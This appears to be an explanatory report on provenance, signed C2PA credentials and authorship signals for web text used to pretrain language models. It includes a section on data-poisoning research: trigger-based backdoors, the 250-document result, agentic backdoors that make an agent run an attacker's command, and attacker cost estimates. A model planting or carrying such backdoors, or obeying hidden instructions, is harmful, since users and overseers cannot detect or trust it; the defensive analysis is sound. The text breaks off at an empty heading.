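# Provenance and source-reputation signals for crawled web text

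## What a crawled page says about its author and date

Provenance signals are evidence of where a text came from, who made it and when. Source-reputation signals are estimates of how much a website deserves trust, based on its history, its links or people's ratings. Both matter to the builders of large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, because these models learn largely from text on the open web. In pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) over billions or trillions of tokens.

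The text is collected by crawlers, programs that visit web addresses, copy what the servers send back and follow links to further pages. Most open training corpora start from the public crawl run by the non-profit Common Crawl. It is too large for anyone to read in full, and anyone who publishes on the web can contribute to it. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) point out in *Persistent Pre-training Poisoning of LLMs* that anyone can edit a Wikipedia article, write a Reddit post or put a billion tokens of arbitrary text on their own website.

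If corpus builders could tell which sources deserve trust, they might keep out pages that an attacker had mass-produced. How well they can do this depends first on what evidence the corpus keeps about each page, which is less than a visitor to the live page might expect.

### From web page to training text

In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied the tools that some website owners use against AI crawlers. One of these tools, Nepenthes, is a "crawler tarpit" that traps crawlers in an endless maze of linked pages full of machine-made text. The researchers traced at least one page from a Nepenthes maze to FineWeb, a widely used open pretraining corpus.

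To fetch a page, a crawler sends a request to a server, which returns a status code, some header lines and the page itself as HTML, the markup language of the web. Common Crawl stores the server's response and information about the request in a format called WARC. The documentation of DuckDB, a database program that can read WARC files, shows a record containing the crawl's own headers, the status code, the server's headers and the HTML body. The crawl's headers include the page's address and the time of the fetch, but there is no standard field for the author or the date of writing.

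The next step is text extraction. Common Crawl publishes its own plain-text version, in which each text refers back to the fetch that produced it, but many corpus builders prefer to run their own extractor on the HTML. Extractors differ in what they keep. FineWeb's discards a list of links as navigation, while the pipeline for C4, an older corpus, renders the full page and keeps the list. Either way, extraction removes the server's headers and the markup, including any author's name or date that the publisher put in hidden tags, unless the builder copies it. A visible byline survives only if the extractor treats it as part of the article. The page's address usually stays attached to the text, and FineWeb also keeps the fetch time.

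A language filter then estimates the text's language. FineWeb's filter classified the Nepenthes page as English with 0.985 confidence, although the page contained nonsense about the Red Sox playing the Dutch "largely outside of the population of Las Vegas".

Quality filters come after that. Many are simple rules, such as requiring most words to contain a letter or a line to end in punctuation. Some pipelines also use a small trained model to score each page. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues ran 1,904 raw Common Crawl responses through their reproductions of three public pipelines. FineWeb's kept 8.7%, C4's kept 15.3%, and the one for DCLM-baseline, another open corpus, kept 0.2%. Language explains much of the loss, since only 28.1% of the sample was English. The rules check the form of the text. When the team rebuilt the page layout of a home-made tarpit and filled it with nonsense, 91.9% of the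 pages survived FineWeb's pipeline. Removing the full stops at the ends of paragraphs reduced that to 16.4%.

Deduplication removes near-identical copies, which can obscure a text's origin a little more because the surviving copy's address may not be where the text first appeared. One page of the home-made tarpit, for example, had 13 addresses. Finally, the builder samples a training set from what remains. Zhang, Rando and colleagues drew 100 billion tokens from an open corpus called Dolma, about 5% of the whole, so any given document had roughly a one in twenty chance of reaching their models. By contrast, builders often show Wikipedia to a model more times than its size alone would warrant.

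Common Crawl captured 53 pages of the Nepenthes maze during the months that FineWeb covers, 36 of them in two monthly crawls. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues searched the FineWeb documents from those two crawls and found one of the 36 pages, with a timestamp that matched the capture to the second. They expected about one, because 3.0% of archived maze pages survived their reproduction of the filters.

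### Four questions about one record

The crawl record holds the address the crawler requested and the response that came back. It directly shows which server sent the page, but not who controls the domain, who wrote the words, or when they wrote them. These four questions are easy to confuse.

A domain is a registered name such as example.org, and a host is one server name under it, such as blog.example.org. The record contains the domain name but no information about who owns it. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues could find the maze in the crawl because people on Reddit had disclosed its address. They could not have learned from the archived page alone that the developer of Nepenthes ran it. Domains also change owners, so the owner on the day of the fetch may differ from the owner a year earlier or later.

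The owner of a domain may not have written the text that appears there. A forum's owner, for example, may have written almost none of the forum's text. No person wrote the text in the Nepenthes maze, because a Markov generator produced it by choosing each next word based on what tends to follow in a sample of real text. The developer of a service called Poison Fountain runs a central feed of deliberately faulty text and code, and other people set up websites that pass crawlers' requests on to that feed. A crawler that visits one of these sites records the site's address, although the text comes from someone else's machine. Unless a publisher has attached a signed manifest (a cryptographic record of claims about a text's origin), a name on the page is only a claim by whoever could edit the page.

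The fetch time sets the latest date the text could have been written. Poison Fountain composes a new response to every request, so its text may be a second old when the crawler stores it. A chapter of Darwin fetched in the same second would have the same timestamp, though it is a century and a half old. A date printed on the page may be accurate, but the site's operator can print any date.

### Provenance, reputation and truth

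A builder with good answers to all four questions would know the text's provenance, but not whether the source has a good record (its reputation) or whether the text is correct.

Proof of who published a page and when doesn't show that its claims are true. In one of the attacks they tested, Zhang, Rando and colleagues trained models on invented dialogues asserting false comparisons, such as that California is larger than Texas. A geographer could publish that claim under a verified name and date, and an anonymous page with the right areas would still be better training text. Proof of authorship does make it possible to hold someone to account, and to drop everything from a source once it has turned out to be bad.

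Reputation is an even less direct signal about the text, because it usually belongs to a whole site. When builders give Wikipedia extra weight, they are in effect judging the site's reputation and applying that judgement to sentences by editors they cannot identify. The judgement may well be right on average, but an attacker needs to exploit only the cases where it is wrong.

Existing quality filters do not check whether text is true. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues had three people inspect a sample of Poison Fountain's output, who found defects such as broken logic or misused functions in 66.5% of the code documents. Yet a public code-filtering pipeline passed 93.6% of Poison Fountain's code, compared with 95.0% of raw source files from GitHub. The trained quality models did no better with prose. The one from DCLM-baseline scored 42.6% of Poison Fountain's text above its threshold for keeping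 a page, but only 11.2% of real English pages from the crawl. Most of the poisoned text imitates technical documentation, which may be why it scores so well.

### Data poisoning and the 250-document result

Data poisoning means placing text where a model builder will train on it, to change how the resulting model behaves. The aim is often a backdoor. A model with a backdoor behaves normally until a particular phrase, the trigger, appears in its input, and then does what the attacker intended. Ordinary testing tends to miss backdoors because the testers do not know the trigger.

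Earlier work measured the attacker's effort as a share of the training data. Zhang, Rando and colleagues poisoned 0.1% of the tokens and found that three of four attacks still had a measurable effect after post-training, which turns a raw model into a chat assistant. The simplest attack, a backdoor that makes the model produce gibberish, persisted at 0.001%. Large models look fairly safe by this measure, because an attacker would have to get a billion tokens into a trillion-token corpus to reach 0.1%.

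Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested whether poisoning should be measured as a share of the training data. They trained models from scratch at four sizes: 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Each model received about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a standard ratio for using computing power efficiently, so the training data grew from roughly 12 billion tokens for the smallest model to 260 billion for the largest. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double the usual amount of data for their size. The team scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each corpus. With three runs of every combination, they trained 72 models.

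The team used the gibberish backdoor again, partly because they could measure it without any post-training. They had each model continue 300 ordinary passages, with and without the trigger at the end, and compared the perplexity of the continuations. Perplexity is high when a text is improbable token by token, and a rise of 50 already means visibly damaged text. By the end of training, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but the attack failed with 100.

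Those 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest's. Under the old assumption that an attacker needs 0.1% of the training text, attacking the largest model would have taken about 155,000 documents of the same length.

Souly and colleagues also found that the number of poisoned examples mattered, rather than their share of the data, in smaller experiments with a backdoor that switches the model from English to German, and in fine-tuning (further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples). But gibberish is an easy behaviour to plant, and a model with 13 billion parameters is small compared with the leading commercial models. The team also did not test whether their backdoors survive realistic post-training. In the language-switching experiments, continued training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor.

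*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the 250-document figure applies only to simple behaviours. The researchers tried to plant a more complex backdoor, which makes an AI agent run an attacker's command on the user's computer, and tested it after post-training. With 250 poisoned documents, the effect was 0% at all three model sizes, from 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, though these were single runs. With 2,500 documents, the largest model ran the command on 1.4% of test prompts, counting a prompt as a success if any of 32 attempts produced it. When poisoned documents made up 0.1% of the tokens, or around half a million documents, the largest model's rate was 92.7% with ordinary text as the trigger and 10.5% with a rare string.

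It is not settled whether larger models are easier targets. At a fixed 0.1%, Hu and colleagues found that success rose steadily with model size. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) reports the reverse for a different attack, which nudges a model to prefer one named entity over another. After instruction tuning, a form of post-training, a 65-million-parameter model retained about 40% of the effect, while models of around a billion parameters retained less than 15%. The two results do not flatly contradict each other, because the attacks, model sizes and post-training all differ.

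In fine-tuning, the effect of poisoning also depends on more than the number of poisoned examples. In *Homeopathic Learning* (2026), training on poisoned examples alone barely produced the behaviour, and mixing in clean examples made the poison work. With 500 poisoned examples, adding more clean data eventually weakened the effect again. The poisoned share of the data remains a natural measure for general damage, as opposed to a hidden trigger. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) finds that a model's performance on clean text worsens roughly as a power of that share.

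A few hundred poisoned documents is a reasonable benchmark for judging source signals against the simplest backdoors. For the one complex backdoor that researchers have tested in this way, the benchmark is thousands to hundreds of thousands. Two of FineWeb's monthly crawls contribute more than 443 million documents, and 250 among them would be about one in 1.8 million. Removing most bad pages may therefore not be enough to prevent a backdoor.

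The 250-document figure counts documents already in the corpus, and Souly and colleagues put theirs there by hand. A real attacker has to get pages crawled, past the filters and into the sample. If the attacker's pages passed FineWeb's filters at the average rate for crawled pages, getting 250 into the corpus would require about 2,900 in the crawl. At the rebuilt tarpit's pass rate of 91.9%, it would require about 270. Anthropic, the AI company that took part in the 250-document study, regards this access as the attacker's main constraint, more than the number of documents. It notes that someone who could guarantee the inclusion of one poisoned page could always make that page longer.

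## Signed credentials for text: the C2PA standard

If attackers are limited mainly by their access to the corpus, a builder could restrict that access further by preferring pages that carry proof of their origin. The most developed standard for such proof is the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) specification for signed manifests, known to the public as Content Credentials. Manifests are usually embedded in image and video files. Methods for text came later, and one of them has led to a dispute with the Unicode Consortium, which maintains the standard that assigns a number to every character in digital text.

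### What a manifest contains

To sign an article, a newspaper's publishing software first writes assertions, which are labelled statements about the article. C2PA's implementation guidance requires one assertion, which records whether the signer created the item or opened an existing one for editing. For new content, this assertion also gives the type of source, and one standard value means that a trained AI model produced the content. If the signer is honest, a corpus builder can therefore learn from the manifest that a text is machine-made.

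Another assertion ties the manifest to the exact content. The software runs the article through a hash function, which turns input of any length into a short number (32 bytes for SHA-256, the function C2PA recommends). Changing one letter of the article gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to write a second text with the same hash. The hash cannot cover the manifest, because the manifest contains the hash, so the assertion lists the part of the file to exclude. C2PA prefers this to listing the hashed parts, because attackers could then add content outside those parts without changing the hash.

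The software then wraps the assertions into a claim and signs it with a private key, a secret number that only the signer should hold. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. The assertions, claim and signature make up the manifest, as C2PA's *Content Credentials* explains.

By itself, the signature proves only that the holder of some key signed the claim. The software therefore adds a certificate, a file in which a certificate authority confirms whose key it is. A higher authority may have signed that authority's own certificate, so a checking program follows the chain upwards until it reaches an authority it already accepts. Web browsers use the same system to check the sites they connect to. C2PA has its own trust list of accepted authorities. The official list dates from version 2.0 of the specification in January 2024, though C2PA (2025) acknowledges in a white paper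 that until recently it was an unofficial list for internal upkeep. A conformance programme, which opened in June 2025 according to the World Privacy Forum's *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA*, now manages the list.

To check a signed article, a program verifies the signature, recomputes the hash and confirms that the certificate chain ends at an authority on the trust list. Each step can fail separately. If someone has altered the article, the hash no longer matches, even though the signature on the claim is still valid. If the signer issued their own certificate, the signature and hash both pass, but the certificate check fails.

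### Three ways to attach a manifest to text

Unlike an image file, a plain text file has no room for metadata that viewers never see, because it contains only its characters. Version 2.4 of the C2PA specification offers three ways to work around this limitation, and the company Encypher maintains a reference library that implements all of them.

The publisher of a web page attaches the manifest through the head of the HTML, which browsers read but do not display. A script element can contain the whole manifest, encoded as text, or a link element can give the address of a manifest stored elsewhere. Encypher's documentation marks the link as the preferred form. A page may have only one manifest, and a checker reports an error if it finds more.

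For source code, configuration files and similar formats, the publisher puts either the manifest's address or the encoded manifest in a comment, which the programs that run the file ignore. A line reading "BEGIN C2PA MANIFEST" comes before the address or manifest, and one reading "END C2PA MANIFEST" comes after it. *c2pa-structured-text 0.1.1*, the documentation of another open-source library, lists the comment styles for Python, SQL, CSS and other languages. HTML also has comments, but this method does not apply to it because HTML has its own method, as *c2pa-html 0.2.0* notes.

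The remaining method is for text with no structure, and it stores the manifest as invisible characters. Unicode has 256 variation selectors, which normally follow a visible character and choose between versions of it, such as the plain and coloured forms of an emoji. A byte also has 256 possible values, so software can convert each byte of the manifest into one selector. It puts the selectors at the end of the text, after an invisible space and a fixed opening sequence that lets a checker find them. Because the selectors are characters, they are copied along with the text when someone copies and pastes it. The specification reserves this method for cases where no other is feasible, according to *Crate c2pa_unstructured_text*, the documentation of a library that implements it.

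With a comment block, the hash covers the raw bytes of the file except the block itself. With invisible characters, the checker first removes the run of selectors. It then converts the remaining text to a standard Unicode form before hashing it, because copying between programs can change how a letter such as é is stored.

### What happens to a signed article

Take an article of 3,000 bytes, or about 500 English words, and a manifest of 2,000 bytes. In UTF-8, the usual encoding of web text, 16 of the variation selectors take up 3 bytes and the other 240 take up 4. If all byte values are equally common in the manifest, it adds

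2,000 × (16 × 3 + 240 × 4) / 256 = 7,875 bytes.

Including the opening sequence, the invisible manifest takes up about 7,900 bytes. The signed article looks unchanged, but its file has grown to 10,900 bytes, nearly three quarters of them invisible. The same manifest would take up about 2,700 bytes inside an HTML script element.

The hidden manifest's size is a nuisance for storage and could be a bigger problem for training. A tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens) may split rare characters into single bytes, in which case the manifest could produce several thousand tokens, compared with perhaps 700 for the article itself. Either way, a builder would want to remove the selectors before training.

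The selectors survive copying, but the hash is less forgiving:

| What someone does with the signed article | Are the selectors still there? | Result of the check |
|---|---|---|
| Copies all of it | Yes | Valid |
| Changes one word | Yes | The hash does not match |
| Quotes a paragraph from the middle | No | Nothing to check |
| Quotes the end, with its invisible tail | Yes | The hash does not match |
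| Pastes two signed articles into one file | Yes, two runs | Error for multiple manifests |
| Retypes it | No | Nothing to check |
| Removes invisible characters | No | Nothing to check |
| Runs the web page through a text extractor | Depends on the extractor | Probably no match |

A failed check is therefore weak evidence of bad faith, because an editor who corrects a typo after signing causes the same failure as a forger who reverses the meaning of a sentence. Text that has lost its selectors looks the same as text that nobody signed.

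Text extraction is the most important case for a training corpus. Even an extractor that keeps the selectors may join lines, drop a caption or include a headline that the publisher left out of the signed text. Unicode normalization removes differences in how letters are stored, but a missing line break still changes the hash. With the HTML method, extraction removes the manifest along with the rest of the page's head.

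C2PA's guidance offers a partial remedy for lost manifests. A publisher can deposit a copy of the manifest in a public repository, where a checker can look it up by a watermark or a fingerprint (a value that stays similar when the content changes slightly). But fingerprint matches are approximate, and C2PA recommends that a person review them. A corpus builder could not do this for hundreds of millions of pages.

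### Checking the raw page first

A builder could avoid most of this damage by checking credentials before extraction, while the crawl record still includes the page's head. For each page with a manifest, the builder's software could verify the signature and the hash on the stored HTML, follow the certificate, and write the signer's name and the result into a separate field. That field could stay attached to the text through the usual extraction and filtering, as the fetch time already does in FineWeb. Computing a hash takes little processing compared with scoring a page with a trained quality model. The public pipelines for FineWeb, C4 and DCLM-baseline don't include this credential check.

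This works best when the manifest is inside the page. When the page only links to it, the builder needs a second file, which Common Crawl will have only if its crawler also fetched that address. By the time a builder processes the archive, the publisher may have moved or replaced the manifest. Encypher's documentation prefers linked manifests, which are less convenient for archived crawls. C2PA's guidance also allows a server to give the manifest's address in its response headers. Common Crawl keeps these headers, but they contain only the address.

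Many sites also build each page separately for every visitor, with different advertisements or related stories. Any such difference changes the hash, so the publisher would have to sign each response as the server sends it, or keep the signed article in a fixed file. If the signed HTML includes a comment section, the publisher's signature also covers whatever visitors wrote there.

### The dispute over invisible characters

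C2PA's designers chose variation selectors because, in the specification's words, they are "specifically designed to be visually non-rendering" and belong to the valid character set. In January 2026, the Unicode experts Constable and Hadley objected to this use in *Embedded Metadata in “Plain” Text*. They accept that the characters are valid but argue that C2PA's use of them does not conform to the Unicode Standard. The standard allows a selector only in a variation sequence, where one selector follows one suitable character, but C2PA strings together thousands. Constable and Hadley also admit that the standard's section on variation selectors does not explicitly mention conformance, and that the scheme is unlikely to disrupt searching or the display of text, which had been the committee's complaint about an earlier proposal for invisible AI labels.

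The Unicode Technical Committee, which decides what goes into the Unicode Standard, took up the paper later that month. The Unicode Consortium's *Approved Minutes of UTC Meeting 186* (2026) record a long discussion of fragility, security and conformance. Participants said that text with embedded metadata is by nature structured data, and that the standard's own wording on conformance had defects. The committee recommended a formal liaison with C2PA and assigned one member to clarify which uses of variation selectors do not conform.

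In March, Freytag, Davis and Scherer (2026) proposed in *Make sequences with multiple variation selectors in a row formally non-conformant* that software treat any selector outside a proper sequence as misplaced. For security reasons, they wanted programs to display each misplaced selector as a missing character rather than interpret it or silently ignore it. Under the proposed definitions, every selector in a C2PA text manifest is misplaced, including the first, because it follows an invisible space that cannot serve as the base of a sequence. The article in the example above would therefore end in about 2,000 placeholder boxes. At least one word processor has already shown such placeholders after text with embedded selectors, apparently because of the font.

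The committee adopted a revised version of the proposal in April for version 18.0 of the standard. According to the Unicode Consortium's *Approved Minutes of UTC Meeting 187* (2026), Mark Davis, one of the proposers, thought its recommendation to make misplaced selectors visible should be stronger. Earlier drafts with stronger wording had failed to win agreement because of edge cases. The committee went further in July and decided to add notes saying that it is non-conformant to interpret misplaced selectors in any way the standard does not sanction, according to the Unicode Consortium's *Draft Minutes of UTC Meeting 188* (2026). Such interpretations include reading a C2PA manifest from the selectors.

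C2PA's representative told the January meeting that the scheme did conform to the rules, and according to the July minutes, this reading of them was the reason for the new wording. The designers can also reply that they reserved the method for cases where nothing else works, and that no alternative keeps a signature attached to a paragraph pasted from a web page into an email. One participant reported in July that some users want this, whatever the law requires.

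Encypher, which says it wrote the C2PA text specification, has a commercial interest in it. Its library is free, but the company sells a service that signs text, manages keys and tracks marked content, and its documentation recommends that service for generating manifests. The company also has proprietary invisible markers that its open verification library cannot detect, so a crawler operator would need the company's service to read them. This commercial interest is a reason to look for independent tests of how well the markers survive in practice, though it doesn't make the specification worse.

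Anyone can still publish text with embedded manifests despite the Unicode decision. The decision's effect will depend on how software makers treat misplaced selectors. Makers of language models have reason to remove them, because an attacker can use the same characters to hide instructions that a model reads but a person does not see. Peter Constable told the July meeting that developers might strip the selectors as a security risk. A corpus builder who wanted both the credential and protection from hidden instructions would have to verify the manifest before deleting the selectors.

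### Article 50 and plain text

Much of the pressure for a text method came from European law. Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires providers of generative AI systems to ensure that their outputs, including text, are "marked in a machine-readable format and detectable as artificially generated or manipulated". Constable and Hadley feared that regulators might expect metadata even in plain text files, and reported that Microsoft would argue for excluding them.

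A code of practice published on 10 June 2026, which independent experts drafted for the European Commission, sets out how providers can comply with the EU AI Act's marking rules. According to *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026), a summary of the final version by the law firm Freshfields, providers generally need at least two layers of marking, such as signed metadata and a watermark. Free-form text cannot carry metadata, so it needs only one layer, which must be a watermark if the text is longer than 200 tokens. The Unicode Consortium's July minutes state that the watermark has to lie in the visible characters, as it does in Google's SynthID-Text. Such a system biases the model's choice of words to form a pattern that a detector can recognise. The pattern survives copying and retyping, but heavy rewriting weakens it.

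The code therefore gives providers no reason to put C2PA manifests into plain text. For other formats, it calls for digitally signed metadata, and IPTC, the news industry's standards body, considers C2PA the only technology that fits that description. Anthropic also treats text and files differently. *Where an AI Watermark Can Hide in Plain Text*, a commentary on the company's announcement, describes a C2PA manifest for files and a watermark for text, and notes that Anthropic published neither the algorithm nor a detector.

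The legal duty took effect on 2 August 2026, though systems already on the market had until 2 December to comply. Signing the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* is voluntary, but it is the simplest way to demonstrate compliance. About 190 organisations had signed by the end of July, according to the Commission.

The watermarks could eventually help builders of training datasets remove text written by cooperating companies' models. Signatories must offer a way to detect their marks and make their detectors work together by 2 February 2027. However, the code guarantees unlimited free access to the detectors only for certain groups, including regulators, the media and independent researchers, and not for companies that want to screen a whole crawl. IPTC also quotes a commitment to retain existing metadata when an AI system transforms input content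 into an output. That wording fits a user who uploads a picture for editing, but it does not obviously oblige anyone to preserve credentials while preparing a training corpus.

Article 50 does little to prevent deliberate poisoning. It places duties on those who provide or deploy AI systems, and an attacker can evade them by running an open-weight model without a watermark or by writing the 250 documents by hand. It also doesn't require publishers to sign articles their staff wrote without AI.

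### What a credential is worth in a training corpus

Nobody seems to have published a count of text pages that carry C2PA manifests, but the methods are too new for the number to be large. Version 2.3 of the specification was current when Constable and Hadley wrote in January 2026, and the dedicated HTML method appears to have arrived with 2.4. Crawls from earlier years, which make up most of the existing open corpora, would contain almost no manifests. Two of the libraries described above were at versions 0.1.1 and 0.2.0, numbers typical of early software.

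A researcher could easily measure adoption by searching the raw HTML of one monthly crawl for the C2PA script type, the link type and the fixed opening sequence of the invisible method, then running a validator on the hits. The share that pass would be as informative as the number of hits, since it would show how often ordinary publishing systems break the hash.

C2PA credentials are opt-in by design, so until many publishers sign, a corpus builder can infer nothing from a missing one. An unsigned page might come from a careful newspaper, a dead author, a hobbyist or an attacker. Dropping all unsigned pages would leave hardly any text. The milder policy of giving signed pages extra weight could also benefit attackers, since they can sign their pages too.

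C2PA's own guidance describes a scenario in which an attacker, Mallory, takes another person's video, replaces its manifest with one he has signed, and passes the footage off as recent. The victim detects the fraud only because a repository holds the original manifest with an earlier timestamp. The same trick is easier with text. An attacker could copy a respectable article, discard the publisher's signature, change two sentences and sign the result, and the new hash would match the altered text.

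The trust list makes an attack harder because the attacker needs a certificate from an accepted authority or access to someone else's signing service. How much harder depends on what the authorities and services check. Encypher's home page lets visitors paste in any text and receive a version signed with a shared key, without an account. A strict validator would reject the result if that key does not lead to an authority on the official list, which is unclear from the page. Even if it does, the signature would show only that the text had passed through Encypher's demonstration, not who wrote it. The difficulty also does not grow with the number of pages, because one key can sign 250 documents or 250,000.

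The problem is worse during early adoption. If one honest page in 10,000 carried a valid credential and an attacker signed all 250 documents of a simple backdoor attack, two of FineWeb's monthly crawls would contain around 44,000 honest signed pages. The attacker's documents would make up about one in 180 of the signed documents, compared with one in 1.8 million of all documents. A builder who sampled signed pages more heavily would therefore help the attacker. This example is hypothetical, but the same thing happens whenever attackers sign more readily than honest publishers do, and attackers have the stronger motive once signing is rewarded.

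Credentials are more useful when the builder looks at who signed. A builder could keep a list of publishers it has reason to trust and treat a valid signature from one of them as evidence that the text came from that publisher unchanged. This would help with republished text, such as a news agency's story on a hundred other sites, where the domain name is weak evidence of origin. The builder could also remove a bad source more easily by finding every page signed with its certificate, on any domain, provided that the result of the signature check had stayed attached to the text.

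## Proving or inferring who wrote a text

A corpus builder who wants a list of trusted signers can start from IPTC's public, machine-readable list of certificates that belong to verified news publishers. The named participants are the broadcasters BBC, CBC/Radio-Canada, WDR, Deutsche Welle, France Télévisions and RTÉ, and the news agencies Agence France-Presse and NTB.

Evidence of who wrote a text can come from sources other than its publisher. A named person can vouch for the text, an issuer can confirm that an unnamed writer is a real human, and writing software can record how a draft developed. Without any such evidence, the builder has to infer authorship from the text alone.

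### Publishers

A certificate authority and IPTC each check a publisher before it joins the list. Under IPTC's certificate policy, updated in November 2026, the certificate authority confirms that the organisation is registered and that the applicant acts on its behalf. Unless the applicant is already a known delegate, IPTC also asks, under its credential policy, for documents showing that they work for the publisher and have authority from its governing body. IPTC then issues a credential that lasts a year. In the first phase, this may be just an email from IPTC's managing director.

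The policy excludes any certificate that a software vendor uses to sign for several customers, because listing it would admit all of those customers. This rules out a shared key like the one used in Encypher's public demonstration.

These checks establish which organisation signed. IPTC states on its *Media Provenance* page that it does not judge whether a publisher's content is true. The certificate doesn't identify the writer either, since the same signature could cover text by a reporter, an advertiser or a language model. An attacker might therefore do better to buy a sponsored article from a listed publisher than to forge its certificate. A stolen signing key would also work for a while. IPTC can revoke a certificate if anyone other than the publisher uses the key, but it normally allows up to 30 days to fix the problem, and a crawler may visit in that time. Revoked certificates can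 also remain on the list, so a builder's software has to check revocation separately.

Founding a fake newspaper would be harder. Under its December 2024 policy, IPTC had not fully opened applications and chose candidates partly by how easily it could prove their identity, which may favour its own members. These restrictions also keep out small honest publishers.

A crawler operator can easily download the list, but there may be little text to check against it. IPTC's WordPress plugin signs the images and videos in a post. A text pipeline discards them, and a valid signature on a photograph proves nothing about the text next to it.

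### Named people

According to C2PA's *Human and Organizational Identity Recommendation*, the main signature on a manifest has represented a "machine" since version 2.0, meaning the application, service or device that made or changed the content. To identify the people and organisations behind the content, C2PA recommends the specifications of the Creator Assertions Working Group (CAWG).

The draft specification *Identity Assertion* (Creator Assertions Working Group, 2024) describes a statement that goes inside the manifest. The credential holder signs a list of the manifest's other assertions, including the content hash, so nobody can move the statement to a different text undetected.

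Organisations can sign with their own certificates, and individuals can use an aggregator, a third party that collects proofs of identity and signs on their behalf. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *Reading CAWG identity assertions*, documentation for open-source C2PA software, lists five kinds of proof: a government identity document, control of a website, membership of an organisation, control of a social media account, and control of a cryptocurrency wallet. Treating all five simply as "verified" would give a new social media account the same weight as a passport, even though a second passport is hard to get and anyone can open another social media account in a few minutes.

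Even the passport doesn't show that its holder wrote the text. The draft specification treats the signature as a sign that the named person authorised the content or helped produce it. Creators certify their own role, as the company Yakoa (2025) notes in a proposal to extend the specification, so someone who lends their name for a fee passes every technical check.

Anyone can set up an aggregator too. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *Using the CAWG identity assertion* warns that accepting self-issued identifiers would let an attacker claim any identity, so the initiative's software trusts only aggregators that the user has added to a list. But a manifest can still be valid overall when its aggregator is untrusted, so a builder who stored only the overall result could record "valid" next to a name that nobody reliable had checked.

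The draft also warns about stolen keys and names spelled with look-alike letters from other alphabets. Reputation is outside its scope. The identity statement is part of the manifest, so a crawler can read it only in the stored page, before text extraction.

### Unnamed but unique people

A personhood credential shows that an account belongs to a real person without revealing which one. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) requires that each issuer give a person at most one credential, and that nobody be able to link that person's activity across services, even if the services and the issuer pool their records.

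To enrol, a person gives the issuer evidence with an offline component, such as appearing in person or presenting a physical document. The issuer puts a credential on the person's device. When that person joins a forum, the device sends a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that it holds a valid credential without revealing the credential. The forum gets a pseudonym that stays the same for that person on that forum and is different everywhere else. The forum can then refuse a second account, limit how much each person posts, or ban someone without knowing their name.

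This procedure does not establish who writes the posts. Adler and colleagues concede that a service may struggle to notice when a verified user hands the account to an AI agent, and they list theft and illicit purchase of credentials among the threats.

People have already bought and sold verified identities. World, formerly Worldcoin, scans people's irises to confirm that each person is unique, and at launch it offered cryptocurrency tokens in return. In 2023, BlockBeats reported that people in China were buying scans from residents of Cambodia, Kenya and other countries for as little as $30, according to CryptoSlate's *Worldcoin faces privacy concerns as iris scan black market emerges*. ForkLog reported that the company acknowledged a few hundred cases and said its precautions did not fully prevent collusion. At $30 each, buying a separate verified identity for each of 250 poisoned documents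 would cost $7,500.

A crawler cannot check a personhood credential. The proof passes between the user's device and the service at sign-up. The public page shows at most a badge that the service chose to display, so a builder would have to trust the service.

The privacy guarantee also makes the credential less useful for a training corpus. A forum can use it to limit each person to one account, but a corpus combines text from millions of sites. One person could post a single document on each of 250 sites under 250 pseudonyms, and the credential is designed so that nobody could link them.

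### Declarations and writing records

The Authors Guild, an organisation of professional writers in the United States, introduced a "Human Authored" mark for books in 2025. The author registers a title and signs an agreement declaring that a human wrote the text, apart from minor help such as spelling and grammar checks. The author may then use a trademarked logo, and the Guild lists the title in a public database. The Guild relies on the author's word. An author with a contract and a career has good reason not to lie, so the mark is some evidence that a human wrote a novel. An anonymous attacker has no such reason and can type "human authored" on any web page. The logo is a picture, so it is lost during text extraction.

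Some writing programs record how a text was written. Grammarly's Authorship feature, for instance, separates the passages a writer typed from those they pasted in. A full keystroke log also stores the time of every key press, so a reviewer can replay the pauses and deletions. The log is decent evidence that somebody typed the text, but a reviewer can't tell from it whether they were composing or copying from another screen. A short script can also produce a similar log by entering prepared text into an editor one character at a time, with pauses and mistakes.

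Records of how a text was typed usually stay with the software company, or go to the teacher or editor who asked for them. A crawler could use them only if the writer published the log or got someone to sign a summary of it. Few people would want their abandoned sentences online, and typing rhythm can help identify a person.

### Identifying an author by style

Stylometry identifies authors by writing habits they seldom think about. Its best-known success concerns the Federalist Papers, the essays of 1787–88 in favour of the US Constitution. Alexander Hamilton and James Madison had each claimed the same twelve. In 1964 the statisticians Frederick Mosteller and David Wallace compared how often each man used common words in his undisputed essays. Hamilton used "upon" far more often than Madison, for example. The combined evidence pointed to Madison as the author of all twelve.

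Modern systems use the same principle with more measurements. They turn each text into a list of numbers, such as the frequencies of common words, letter sequences and punctuation marks, and find the candidate author whose known writing has the most similar numbers.

Choosing between two candidates is much easier than choosing among everyone on the web. In a 2012 study of blogs, Narayanan and colleagues gave their system 100,000 possible authors, and its first guess was right about 20% of the time. When they let it decline to answer, its precision (the share of its answers that were correct) rose above 80%, but its recall (the share of all texts it attributed correctly) fell to about 10%.

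Lermen, Paleka and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, used language models to match pseudonymous accounts that belonged to the same person. In the best case, their system found 68% of the matches at 90% precision, while the best older method found almost none. The models rely heavily on what people mention about themselves, such as a job, a city or a hobby, so the result is only partly about style.

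Methods that infer authorship from style are more useful for identifying an honest anonymous blogger than for catching someone poisoning a dataset, because they only work if the candidates include the true author and there is earlier writing by that person to compare. An attacker can start with no published writing or ask a model to imitate somebody else. A dataset builder might still use stylistic similarity to group suspicious documents from unrelated sites, but templates and shared software also make innocent pages look alike.

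### How much of the crawl is machine-written

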